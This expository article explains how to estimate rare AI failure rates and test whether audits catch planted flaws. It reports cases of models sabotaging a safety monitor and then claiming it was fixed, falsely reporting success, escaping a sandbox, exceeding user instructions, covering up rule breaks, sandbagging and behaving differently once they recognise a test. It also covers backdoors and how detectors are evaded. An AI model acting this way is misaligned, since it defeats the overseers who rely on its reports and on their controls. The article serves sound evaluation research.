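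WildChat's forecasts are surprisingly accurate for such old data. In a companion analysis with two more models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a similar rate to real use, although no conversation from 2023 could have contained it.

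For six failure types that mostly concern agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, the forecasts' errors were about 37 times larger than for the other types. This isn't surprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models with published results from Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.973. One explanation is that ordinary chats reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour in extreme situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest another, that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults such as overconfidence, even though its scenarios are designed to find rare and serious ones. They don't know which explanation is right, but if it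 is the second, neither ranking is much help in predicting which model is more likely to do something disastrous.

### What the unflagged outputs could hide

Reliable labels are harder to get than simulated replies. When failures are rare, using a fixed number of human labels on random outputs is usually a waste. When Reichherzer and colleagues labelled random outputs, using the same number of labels as their own method needed, they found no failures in most of their test cases.

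A natural approach is to have a judge go through every output and have people label only the ones it flags. Suppose the judge flags 1,200 of a million outputs. At five minutes each, people take 100 hours to check these, and they confirm that 300 are failures. They now know how many of the flagged outputs are failures, but they haven't looked at any of the other 998,800.

So they check 5,000 of the unflagged outputs at random, which takes another 417 hours, and find no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate among unflagged outputs could still be as high as 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%. Since

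$$998{,}800 \times \frac{3}{5{,}000} \approx 600$$

the unflagged outputs could still contain about 600 failures, twice as many as people confirmed. The total may therefore lie anywhere from 300 to 900 per million. The judge's sensitivity is equally uncertain, and could be anything from 33% to 100%.

The 300 per million is a sound minimum for the failure rate and 900 is a ceiling, so it would be wrong to report either as the rate itself. To bring the 600 down to 60, people would have to check 50,000 unflagged outputs without finding a failure. One failure among the original 5,000 would have represented about 200 in the whole unflagged group and raised the best estimate from 300 to 500.

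### Stratified sampling and active testing

Checking flagged and unflagged outputs separately is a simple form of *stratified sampling*. The developer divides the outputs into groups, labels some from each and combines the results according to the groups' sizes. If group $h$ contains a share $W_h$ of all outputs and people find a failure rate of $\hat p_h$ in their sample from it, the overall estimate is

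$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\hat p_h$$

Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of traffic lets reviewers read many more outputs from a dangerous group without exaggerating the overall rate. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed how to divide a fixed number of labels among the groups to minimize the expected error. Each group's number of labels should be proportional to $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, where $W_h$ is the group's share of traffic and $p_h$ is its failure rate, so large groups and groups with mixed results get more.

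Suppose that in 1% of tasks the file assistant deletes something outside the folder it was asked to tidy, and that 5% of those tasks are failures, compared with one in 100,000 of all other tasks. A random sample of 2,000 tasks would contain about one failure, and the standard error of the estimated failure rate would be about as large as the true rate. Splitting the same 2,000 labels by Neyman's rule, with about 820 for the 1% group and 1,180 for the rest, cuts the standard error to about 23% of the true rate. A random sample would need roughly 36,000 labels to do as well.

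The rule requires the failure rates, which the developer is trying to find out, so the developer has to guess them from the judge's scores or an older model. A bad guess can make the result look more precise than it is. In this example, people checking the 1,180 tasks from the large group would almost certainly find no failures. But unless they already knew that failures there were so rare, they couldn't rule out a rate of about 0.25%, five times the estimated total.

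*Active testing* applies the same idea to individual outputs. A cheaper model, the *surrogate*, predicts where the tested model is likely to be wrong, and the developer labels those cases more often. If the developer labels a case with probability $\pi_i$, a failure found there counts as $1/\pi_i$ failures, so a failure in a case with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100.

Active testing used to take too much compute for large language models, because the surrogate needed retraining after each batch of labels. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found that a fixed surrogate works well, and that it can be smaller than the tested model and needs only some examples in its prompt. They could also choose good cases without running the tested model on the whole pool. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*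 (2026) extends the approach to tasks with free-form answers and reports errors close to those of an ideal allocation that uses the true values.

Both studies concern ordinary performance, where errors are common. For rare failures, active testing shares the weakness of importance sampling with a bad substitute, because people will seldom label a dangerous case that the surrogate confidently rates as safe. Reserving some labels for cases chosen purely at random limits this problem.

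### Combining human and model labels

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small set of human labels with a large set of labels from a judge. For a failure rate, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the estimate as

$$\hat R = \hat R_M + \lambda\left(\hat R_J - \hat R'_J\right)$$

Here $\hat R_M$ is the share of outputs in the small set that people label as failures, $\hat R'_J$ is the share of the same outputs that the judge flags, and $\hat R_J$ is the share that it flags in the large set. $\lambda$ sets how much weight the judge's labels get. If the judge flags too much, it does so in both sets, and the subtraction removes the excess. This works as long as both sets are random samples of the same traffic.

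Suppose people label 1,000 outputs and find 50 failures, or 5%. The judge flags 60 of the same outputs, 45 of them correctly. It also flags 7% of another 100,000 outputs. With $\lambda$ at 1, the estimate is 5% + (7% − 6%) = 6%. The estimate goes up because the judge's labels suggest that the small set happened to contain slightly fewer failures than usual. Its standard error is about 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.69 for the human labels alone, so adding the judge's labels reduces the error as much as about 1,300 more human labels would.

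The gain is much smaller for rare failures. Suppose again that there are a million outputs with 1,200 flags, and that the 300 confirmed failures are the only ones. If people label 5,000 outputs at random, they can expect to find one or two failures and six flags. With $\lambda$ at 1, the standard error is about 420 per million, which is worse than the 245 they would get by ignoring the judge. The best value of $\lambda$, 0.25, lowers the error only to about 210. Checking all 1,200 flags takes less than a quarter of the labels and gives an exact count for that group, so it's a far better use of people's time.

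An inaccurate model judge limits how many human labels can be saved, even when the outcome is common. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that a language model agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better only 68.34% of the time. If each answer won half the time, labels of that quality would reduce the number of human labels needed by at most about 13%. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the model and people will agree, and using it to filter the model's labels.

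*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines the two sets of labels differently, using limits on how bad the judge can be. When failures are rare, those limits have to be very tight, for the same reason the Rogan-Gladen correction needs a very precise false-positive rate.

### Does dangerous behaviour look unusual?

*Anomaly detection* needs no labelled failures. The developer collects outputs that are mostly fine, works out what is typical of them and flags anything very different. A common measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*. If $x$ is a list of measurements of one output, $\mu$ their averages over the ordinary outputs and $\Sigma$ a table of how they vary together, the distance is

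$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

With a single measurement, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, it also reflects unusual combinations. For example, the file assistant often handles small folders and often deletes hundreds of files, but doing both in the same request would be unusual. For language models, the measurements are often taken from the model's internal activity.

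Anomaly detection is attractive because nobody has to describe the failure beforehand. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) contrasts it with methods for finding *backdoors*, bad behaviour that someone has hidden in a model. Those methods usually assume that a rare code word or pattern in the input triggers the behaviour. Anomaly detection makes no assumption about the cause, but it does assume that dangerous behaviour differs measurably from ordinary behaviour.

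Anomaly detectors have had mixed results in tests on deliberately flawed models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) scores detectors by the probability that they rate a random abnormal output as stranger than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a backdoor with a simple trigger, standard detectors that use the model's internal activity scored above 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor well. On a harder backdoor, the Mahalanobis detector scored close to 0.5, even though the model did misbehave. Researchers can also defeat such detectors by training a model so that its internal activity looks the same for normal and abnormal outputs. The paper's own method, which doesn't rely on patterns of activity, stayed nearly perfect on the harder backdoor and wasn't affected by this training.

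Even a detector with a score of 0.99 would produce many false alarms. If its scores for normal and abnormal outputs followed bell curves of equal spread, it would have to flag about 22,000 of every million harmless outputs to catch 90% of failures.

Failures in real agents can also look normal. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines *false success*, in which an agent reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't, so the user sees the same message as after a real success. Among 1,730 failed runs on the tau2-bench benchmark, the share that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a version of Qwen3-Max. On another benchmark, AppWorld, the share was 75.8%.

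The record of the agent's actions may still help reveal false claims of success, but the pattern varies with task difficulty. On easy AppWorld tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to other programs, compared with 37 for agents that failed without claiming success. On hard tasks, the agents that falsely claimed success made more calls, averaging 51 compared with 34. A detector that had learned from easy tasks to distrust short runs would therefore tend to flag the wrong runs on hard ones.

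The opposite mistake, flagging harmless behaviour, is at least as common, since most unusual behaviour is harmless. For example, an assistant working in a folder with Georgian file names will do things it seldom does elsewhere. Monitors that look specifically for unsafe actions also raise false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) finds that false and true alarms often get similar scores, so reading the highest-scoring alarms first does little to separate them. It proposes learning what safe runs look like from those the monitor confidently passed, then searching the alarms for similar runs. But the runs a monitor passes confidently may not be representative of the safe runs it flags, so a program that learned from them without correcting for this could repeat the monitor's mistakes.

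Someone also has to sort the anomalies that turn out to matter into types. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for groups of agents, let a model describe each anomaly in its own words instead of choosing from a list. This caught new types of failure, but the model gave similar cases different names, such as "Inconsistent Context Interpretation" and "Contextual Ambiguity Anomaly". Counting these as separate types would inflate a Good-Turing estimate of how many failures remain unseen.

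Comparing models with one another is a promising way to reduce the number of harmless oddities. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that looks for actions distinctive of one model or group of models and passes them to people to judge. A strong model may have learned to cheat in ways that a weaker one never did, and the comparison can pick out those actions because it filters out the routine steps both models take. Strange folders also matter less if both models worked on the same ones. But the comparison also filters out any failure the models share. If the old and new versions of the file assistant both follow links out of the folder they are cleaning, that will look routine.

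## Checking whether the evaluation would have caught the failure

A developer may run the fixed tests, replay old conversations, read the flagged outputs and find nothing serious. The file assistant may be safe, or it may have a flaw that this evaluation can't reveal. Which is more likely depends partly on the evaluation's sensitivity, which is the probability that the test cases, the judge and the people reading the results would together expose a serious flaw if the model had one. A judge that recognises 90% of bad deletions doesn't help if no test case provokes one.

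Suppose that 5% of models like this one have a serious flaw, and that the evaluation never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are flawed. With a sensitivity of 50%, the evaluation catches 25 of these and passes the other 25, along with all 950 sound models. A model with a clean result therefore has a 25 in 975 chance of being flawed, or 2.6%. With a sensitivity of 90%, only 5 flawed models pass, and the chance falls to 5 in 955, or 0.5%. In general, if $\pi$ is the probability of a flaw before testing and $s$ is the sensitivity, the probability after a clean result is

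$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)}$$

If $s$ is zero, this equals $\pi$, and the developer has learned nothing. Repeating the evaluation may not help much either. Two evaluations that each have 50% sensitivity and miss flaws independently would reduce the 5% to 1.3%. But running the same evaluation twice could leave it close to 2.6%, because whatever hid the flaw the first time will probably hide it again.

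### Planting a flaw for someone else to find

To measure sensitivity, a developer needs models known to have a serious flaw. Real examples are scarce, so researchers make their own. One team trains a flaw into a model, and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a flaw deliberately put into a model. They gave the model a hidden objective based on *reward hacking*, which means exploiting mistakes in how a training process scores answers, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. This is encouraging, since asking the model wouldn't have worked. But all four teams were looking for the same flaw, so the result is only weak evidence of how many different flaws they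 would find. The researchers also couldn't repeat the exercise with the same people, who by then knew the answer.

AI agents can start each run afresh. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) reports that an agent found the same hidden objective in 13% of runs. In one successful run, it noticed signs in the model's internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing. The agent tended to fixate on its early guesses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. That figure may be too high, because they had used this exercise while developing the agent. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

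Seven out of ten is a very rough estimate of sensitivity. With 95% confidence, the true figure could be anywhere from 35% to 93%, so a clean result could reduce the original 5% to anywhere between 3.3% and 0.4%. Even a perfect record proves little if only a few flaws were planted. When auditors find all $k$ planted flaws, the lowest sensitivity they can't rule out is $0.05^{1/k}$, which is 37% for three flaws. They would need to find 29 out of 29 to be confident that the sensitivity is above 90%. This calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that the planted flaws are a random sample of the flaws a model might really have.

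### Evidence lost in the summary

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but didn't train them to hide it. They added two harmless versions for comparison. Anthropic's auditing tool Petri then used about 700 instructions to produce some 2,100 conversations with the models, and a researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

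He classified all five correctly. In one conversation, a user asked a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur emptied the lists of warning phrases that the monitor searched for, then reported that it had fixed the problem.

By itself, the automated audit would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always identified the sabotage correctly, but this information didn't reach the overall report. The sabotage didn't show up in the average scores either, probably because all five models often behaved oddly in milder ways. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading conversations with high scores for worrying behaviour.

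The saboteurs were harder to detect because the harmless models used for comparison were stranger than the Claude models Anthropic releases. Average scores alone would have been enough to distinguish all three saboteurs from the released Sonnet 4.5. But averages are likely to be less useful for detecting rare failures. If the file assistant destroys data in 2 of 2,000 test conversations, the average score will hardly change, even if the judge labels both correctly. Somebody should therefore read the worst conversations, even when the average looks good.

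### Detection rates in AuditBench

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection of flawed models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into a model in four ways, which gave 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

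With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Some extra tools helped a lot, while others made it worse:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---:|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, from many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, from many varied openings | 53.2% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
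| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The Petri summaries contained useful evidence, but agents that read them questioned the model only about a third as often as agents that didn't. Half of the agents that read them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which wasn't among the 14 behaviours. The summaries helped agents identify a model's habit of agreeing with users who were wrong, raising success from 17 of 64 runs to 41. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, success fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. A single sensitivity figure would hide this difference, so a developer should measure sensitivity separately for each failure type.

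One of the behaviours had a rare trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Agents using ordinary chat rarely found this because they had no reason to say they worked there. When agents had the model write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they were from Anthropic. The agents followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This method can find a trigger nobody has thought of, but it probably works only if the trigger was prominent in the training data. The file assistant's training may never have included a folder with links to live files.

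How a model acquired its flaw also made a large difference. Some models learned the behaviour from invented documents describing it, and others by imitating conversations that showed it. All were then trained not to confess, some more strongly than others. Averaged over all the tools, the agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models given documents and the weaker training, but in only 22.2% on those given conversations and the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. With the 5% prior, a clean result would leave a 2.5% chance of a flaw at 51.3% sensitivity and a 3.9% chance at 22.2%.

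These success rates could understate how well a real audit would do, because a stronger model or a person might do better than this agent. They could also overstate it, because the agent was told that every model had a planted behaviour and was allowed ten guesses at what it was. The benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly report a planted behaviour, since all 56 models had one.

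### When sound models fail the audit

False alarms were a serious problem in an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, with FAR.AI and Anthropic. The exercise, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), studied *sandbagging*, in which a model hides how capable it is. One team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also prepared three harmless models and gave some of them odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

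The investigators spent 160 hours on the five models and classified only one correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly labelled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. After another 80 hours, during which they were allowed to train the models, they still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected on average from tossing a coin for each model.

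A clean result is nearly as reassuring when a tenth of sound models fail an evaluation as when none do. With a sensitivity of 50%, a pass lowers the probability of a flaw from 5% to 2.8% instead of 2.6%. But if sound models fail more often than flawed ones, as they did in this exercise, passing makes a flaw more likely. Five models are far too few to establish such a pattern, and the opposing team had designed the sound ones to cause false alarms. The exercise does show that an audit needs to include sound models as well as flawed ones, since auditors who accuse every model would find every planted flaw.

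Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. After training on one correct answer to a test question, the sandbagging models performed at their full ability. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the improvement didn't show which models had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know how capable a model is doesn't need to know that, but the method doesn't help with a file assistant that sometimes deletes the wrong folder.

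### Do planted flaws resemble accidental ones?

All these measurements depend on how closely planted flaws resemble accidental ones. Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training the model on a single behaviour, which tends to leave clear traces in a small part of its internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make planted flaws easier to find than flaws that emerge more diffusely.

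Planted flaws could also be harder to find than ones that arise on their own. Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their models, so the models never had to reason about it. A model that decided by itself to sandbag might write its reasons in its chain of thought, where a monitor could read them. But it might also adapt to attempts to make it perform better.

Of Anthropic's exercises, the one that came closest to testing for an accidental flaw used four versions of Claude Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), researchers made these versions subtly misaligned using realistic variants of the company's normal training process. The automated audit rated all four as less well aligned than the models they were compared with, and a brief human review found highly concerning deception in each. This is better evidence than a test using an artificial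 flaw, such as a habit of praising Anthropic's researchers. But the flaws affected many of the models' responses, and the auditors had other models to compare them with.

Most planted flaws also show up far too often to represent a rare failure. In an audit of 2,100 suitable conversations, a flaw that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 has an 88% chance of appearing at least once. For a flaw that occurs in one in 10,000, the chance is 19%, and even then the judge could miss it or the summary could leave it out. A developer could plant the same file-deletion flaw at several rates to find the rate at which the audit stops catching it. This would be more useful than a single detection rate for flaws of unknown frequency.

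### Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview

Anthropic used this kind of evidence when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected customers in April 2026. It concluded that the risk of the model autonomously causing serious harm was very low, though higher than for earlier models. It argued partly that the audit would probably have detected a model consistently working against the company.

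The argument depends on a distinction between two forms of misalignment. In *coherent* misalignment, a model has broadly consistent bad goals that influence most of what it does, even if it often conceals them. In *context-dependent* misalignment, a model behaves badly only in certain situations and is genuinely well behaved in others. Anthropic considers the coherent form more dangerous, because such a model could recognise its best opportunities and coordinate many small actions, but also easier to detect, because many different inputs could bring it out.

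To hide from an audit, a coherently misaligned model would have to keep a secret for a long time. Anthropic tested this by giving models a password and telling them never to reveal it, while an agent tried to extract it. None of the recent models could keep the password reliably over long conversations, and Mythos Preview was worse at it than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. This is reasonable evidence, but it has gaps. Having the password in the prompt may make it unusually hard to keep, and Anthropic can't rule out that the model deliberately did badly. A technical error had also let the model's private reasoning affect its score in 8% of training episodes, which could have taught it to be more careful about what it wrote in that reasoning.

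Anthropic reports four exercises that tested an audit on deliberately misaligned models. The audit detected these models in every exercise except the latest. For that one, researchers trained a model to insert bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file. The audit never produced these circumstances.

Anthropic says this fits its claim that an audit may miss behaviour that occurs rarely or never in the tests and in the company's own use. It points out that its monitoring detected the inserted bugs and its checks on training data flagged the data used to plant the flaw. A real model with this flaw also wouldn't have caused harm at the time, because Anthropic's staff weren't using it with memory files in this way.

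That reply is fair for current use, but Anthropic acknowledges that a new tool or a new way of storing memory could trigger the flaw at any time. The exercise also shows that success on easier flaws doesn't carry over to flaws that auditors would struggle to provoke. Anthropic had worked extensively to make the flaw hard to find in only one of its major exercises. The earlier record can't establish high sensitivity to well-hidden flaws, and the newest result suggests that sensitivity is low for at least one kind.

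Anthropic's conclusion could still be correct. It also rests on pilot use inside the company, monitoring and the good behaviour of earlier models, though Anthropic gives that behaviour less weight than before because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was unusually large. An audit of moderate sensitivity doesn't need to add much evidence for someone who already thinks a coherently misaligned model is very unlikely. The audit is much weaker support for the claim that Mythos Preview has no dangerous behaviour confined to rare circumstances, and Anthropic says it relies relatively more on internal use and monitoring for that claim.

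### Recognising a test

An evaluation can include the right situation and still miss the failure if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work, some from OpenAI's tests and some from ordinary use, and asked it which kind each was. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The giveaways were often simple, such as an exam-style question or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

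If a model misbehaved only in conversations that this detector classified as real, it could misbehave in about 95% of real conversations but in at most 1.1% of the test cases. A very large set of such tests might therefore reveal almost nothing. This is a worst case, because the researchers had asked the detector, a separate copy of the model, to look for signs of a test. A model that could recognise a test if asked may not think about it while working.

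Williams and colleagues also read GPT-5.2's reasoning. The model explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. They separately measured *metagaming*, a broader term for reasoning about how somebody outside the scenario might grade or monitor the model, and found it in 62 to 76% of the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. In deployment simulation, where the model answers real past conversations again, all three measures stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use, which is a substantial advantage over invented scenarios.

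Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that models that don't reason in writing mention being in a test less than 1% of the time, and that they can recognise one without saying so. OpenAI faced this problem when it tested whether its model o3 would falsify records. Between a late stage of o3's capabilities training and its release, metagaming (reasoning about the test itself) fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of cases, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing about the test.

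Other evaluators have the same problem. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no unprompted sabotage by four Claude models, including Mythos Preview, in a suite of 297 scenarios. But every model could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real deployment data when asked to. UK AISI therefore couldn't rule out that the models had behaved better because they recognised the test.

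Being able to recognise the scenarios evidently didn't make every model behave perfectly. In another part of the evaluation, the researchers gave each model a task in which earlier steps had begun some sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7 may be safer, or it may be better at working out what the test is for. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a separate case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

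### Better or worse behaviour under test

In one OpenAI study, models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one might expect a model that recognises a test to behave better in it. The tests therefore overstated how often these models ignored warnings. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about what the test measures can help explain the difference.

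Suppose a test folder contains a note saying that nobody should delete the files in it, and the user has asked the file assistant to free up space. If the assistant treats the test as a measure of whether it can finish the job, it may override the note and delete the files, though it might follow the same note on a real person's computer. If it treats the test as a measure of caution, it may leave the files alone but delete them in real use. The assistant has detected the test in both cases, but the measured failure rate is too high in the first and too low in the second.

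*HarvestBench* (2026), a farming game that measures whether agents will give something up to avoid running over animals, provides some evidence for this explanation. A Claude Sonnet model ran over 19% of the animals when it wasn't told about a test. Telling it that this was an evaluation reduced the figure to 10%, while a Claude Haiku model showed no significant change. Telling the models that the evaluation scored animal deaths had a much larger effect, reducing the figure to below 1% for both.

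OpenAI also found that models with better test scores generally did better in real use, so the tests still helped to compare them. The comparison is fair if both models misread the test in about the same way. It is less trustworthy between model generations, because a newer model may spot inconsistencies in a simulated tool that an older one missed. If a new file assistant deletes half as many test files as the old one, part of the improvement may come from the new assistant guessing the purpose of the test more accurately.

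A model can also misidentify real people as part of a test. UK AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 had tried to attack people outside the task during one of its cyber evaluations in July 2026. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) reports that the model incorrectly stated that these people were simulated. A developer who treats bad behaviour in a test as harmless because the model identified the situation as simulated should consider what would happen if the model were wrong.

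Evaluators can check for these effects by making the test more realistic and seeing whether the results change. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri real system instructions, tool descriptions and code. Its conversations became much harder to distinguish from real use, with the score for this rising from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. This suggests that the artificial setting hadn't distorted that measurement much, although the conversations were still far from perfectly realistic.

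Researchers can also interfere with a model's ability to recognise tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. When Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, the model cooperated modestly more often with misuse and harmful instructions, but its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic treats this as some evidence that the model wasn't hiding worse behaviour, but acknowledges it hasn't shown that the method would reveal such behaviour in its audits. It could test this by planting a flaw that appears only when the model believes a conversation is real.

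## Releasing in stages and learning from what the tests missed

An audit that catches most planted flaws can still miss a real one, and developers often find this out only when people start using the model. *Staged release* limits the damage. The developer gives the model to a few people first, watches what it does, and widens access step by step while keeping the ability to stop the release. Tests missed several well-documented failures in 2025 and 2026, for quite different reasons.

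### A common failure that nobody measured

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on Friday 25 April, the problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

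Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran fixed tests of mathematics, coding and chat, along with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Experts also talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The fixed tests generally looked good and the trial users liked the update. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Willison says OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the experts.

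This failure wasn't rare in any of the three senses. Flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI's staff had already discussed it as a risk, but no test in the release process measured it. A labelled set of a few hundred conversations would probably have caught it, with a judge comparing how the old and new versions responded to, for example, a bad business plan.

The A/B test measured which answers people preferred, and people often like flattery, so a bigger test wouldn't have helped. OpenAI suspects that training on users' thumbs-up ratings contributed to the problem. If so, the test relied on much the same measure that had helped cause the problem. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy, and says it will block a release over concerns it can't fully quantify, even when the A/B results look good.

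### Failures that appeared in long runs

OpenAI's long-running model, the one that got past a security scanner, failed in ways that tests built for shorter tasks had not captured. In one internal evaluation, it worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model. It was told to post the results only to Slack, but the benchmark's rules called for submitting them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's rules. Its sandbox should have prevented this, but OpenAI reports that the model spent an hour looking for a weakness and found one. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

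The failure depended on a rare situation in which a model has a reason to cross a boundary and enough time and skill to do so. A labelled dataset could have included this case, and the benchmark was nearly such a dataset. But the older models would have passed because they were unable to cross the boundary, which is poor evidence that a more capable successor would respect it.

OpenAI paused access to the model and trained it to remember instructions over long runs, which its models had been bad at. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI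 gives no counts, and a replayed task may go differently by chance.

Anthropic tried to catch such problems before its staff began using Mythos Preview as a coding agent. Its *System Card* (2026) describes a 24-hour window in which the company kept the model away from its internal coding tools and ran about a dozen checks in parallel. These included a larger version of its automated audit, a replay of a week of real coding requests from staff, and attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The checks found no coherent bad goals, but they showed that the model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had made up. Anthropic opened the model to staff on 24 February 2026.

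The most concerning behaviour emerged afterwards, when Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. When one researcher asked the model to end a particular evaluation on a shared server, it ended all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, it posted internal technical material on a public page against the user's wishes. A few times, it broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million records of coding sessions.

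A labelled set could have included the shared server as a test case with a dozen running jobs, a request to end one of them, and a program to check that the other eleven were still running. One incident doesn't show how often the model would have failed that test. The cover-ups look more like rare responses, which a set of ordinary tasks would be very unlikely to catch. If they happened once in a million sessions, even a test of 100,000 ordinary sessions would have about a 90% chance of missing them. Tasks that give the model something to hide might do better, since Anthropic acknowledges that cover-ups may be more common in such settings.

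Anthropic gives several reasons for the miss. Its auditing tool cannot easily simulate very long sessions, and the short deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. Restricting the model to a small group also reduced the variety of tasks it was given. Any staged release has this last problem to some degree, because the restrictions that make the first stage safe also make it less like the later ones.

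The early versions of Mythos Preview looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6 on every assessment that measured only the model's inclinations. The extra risk came from their greater ability and the new uses staff found for them. An evaluation that tracked only the failure rate would have shown an improvement, even though each failure could now do more damage.

### Tests that caused harm

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, had entered the systems of three real organisations.

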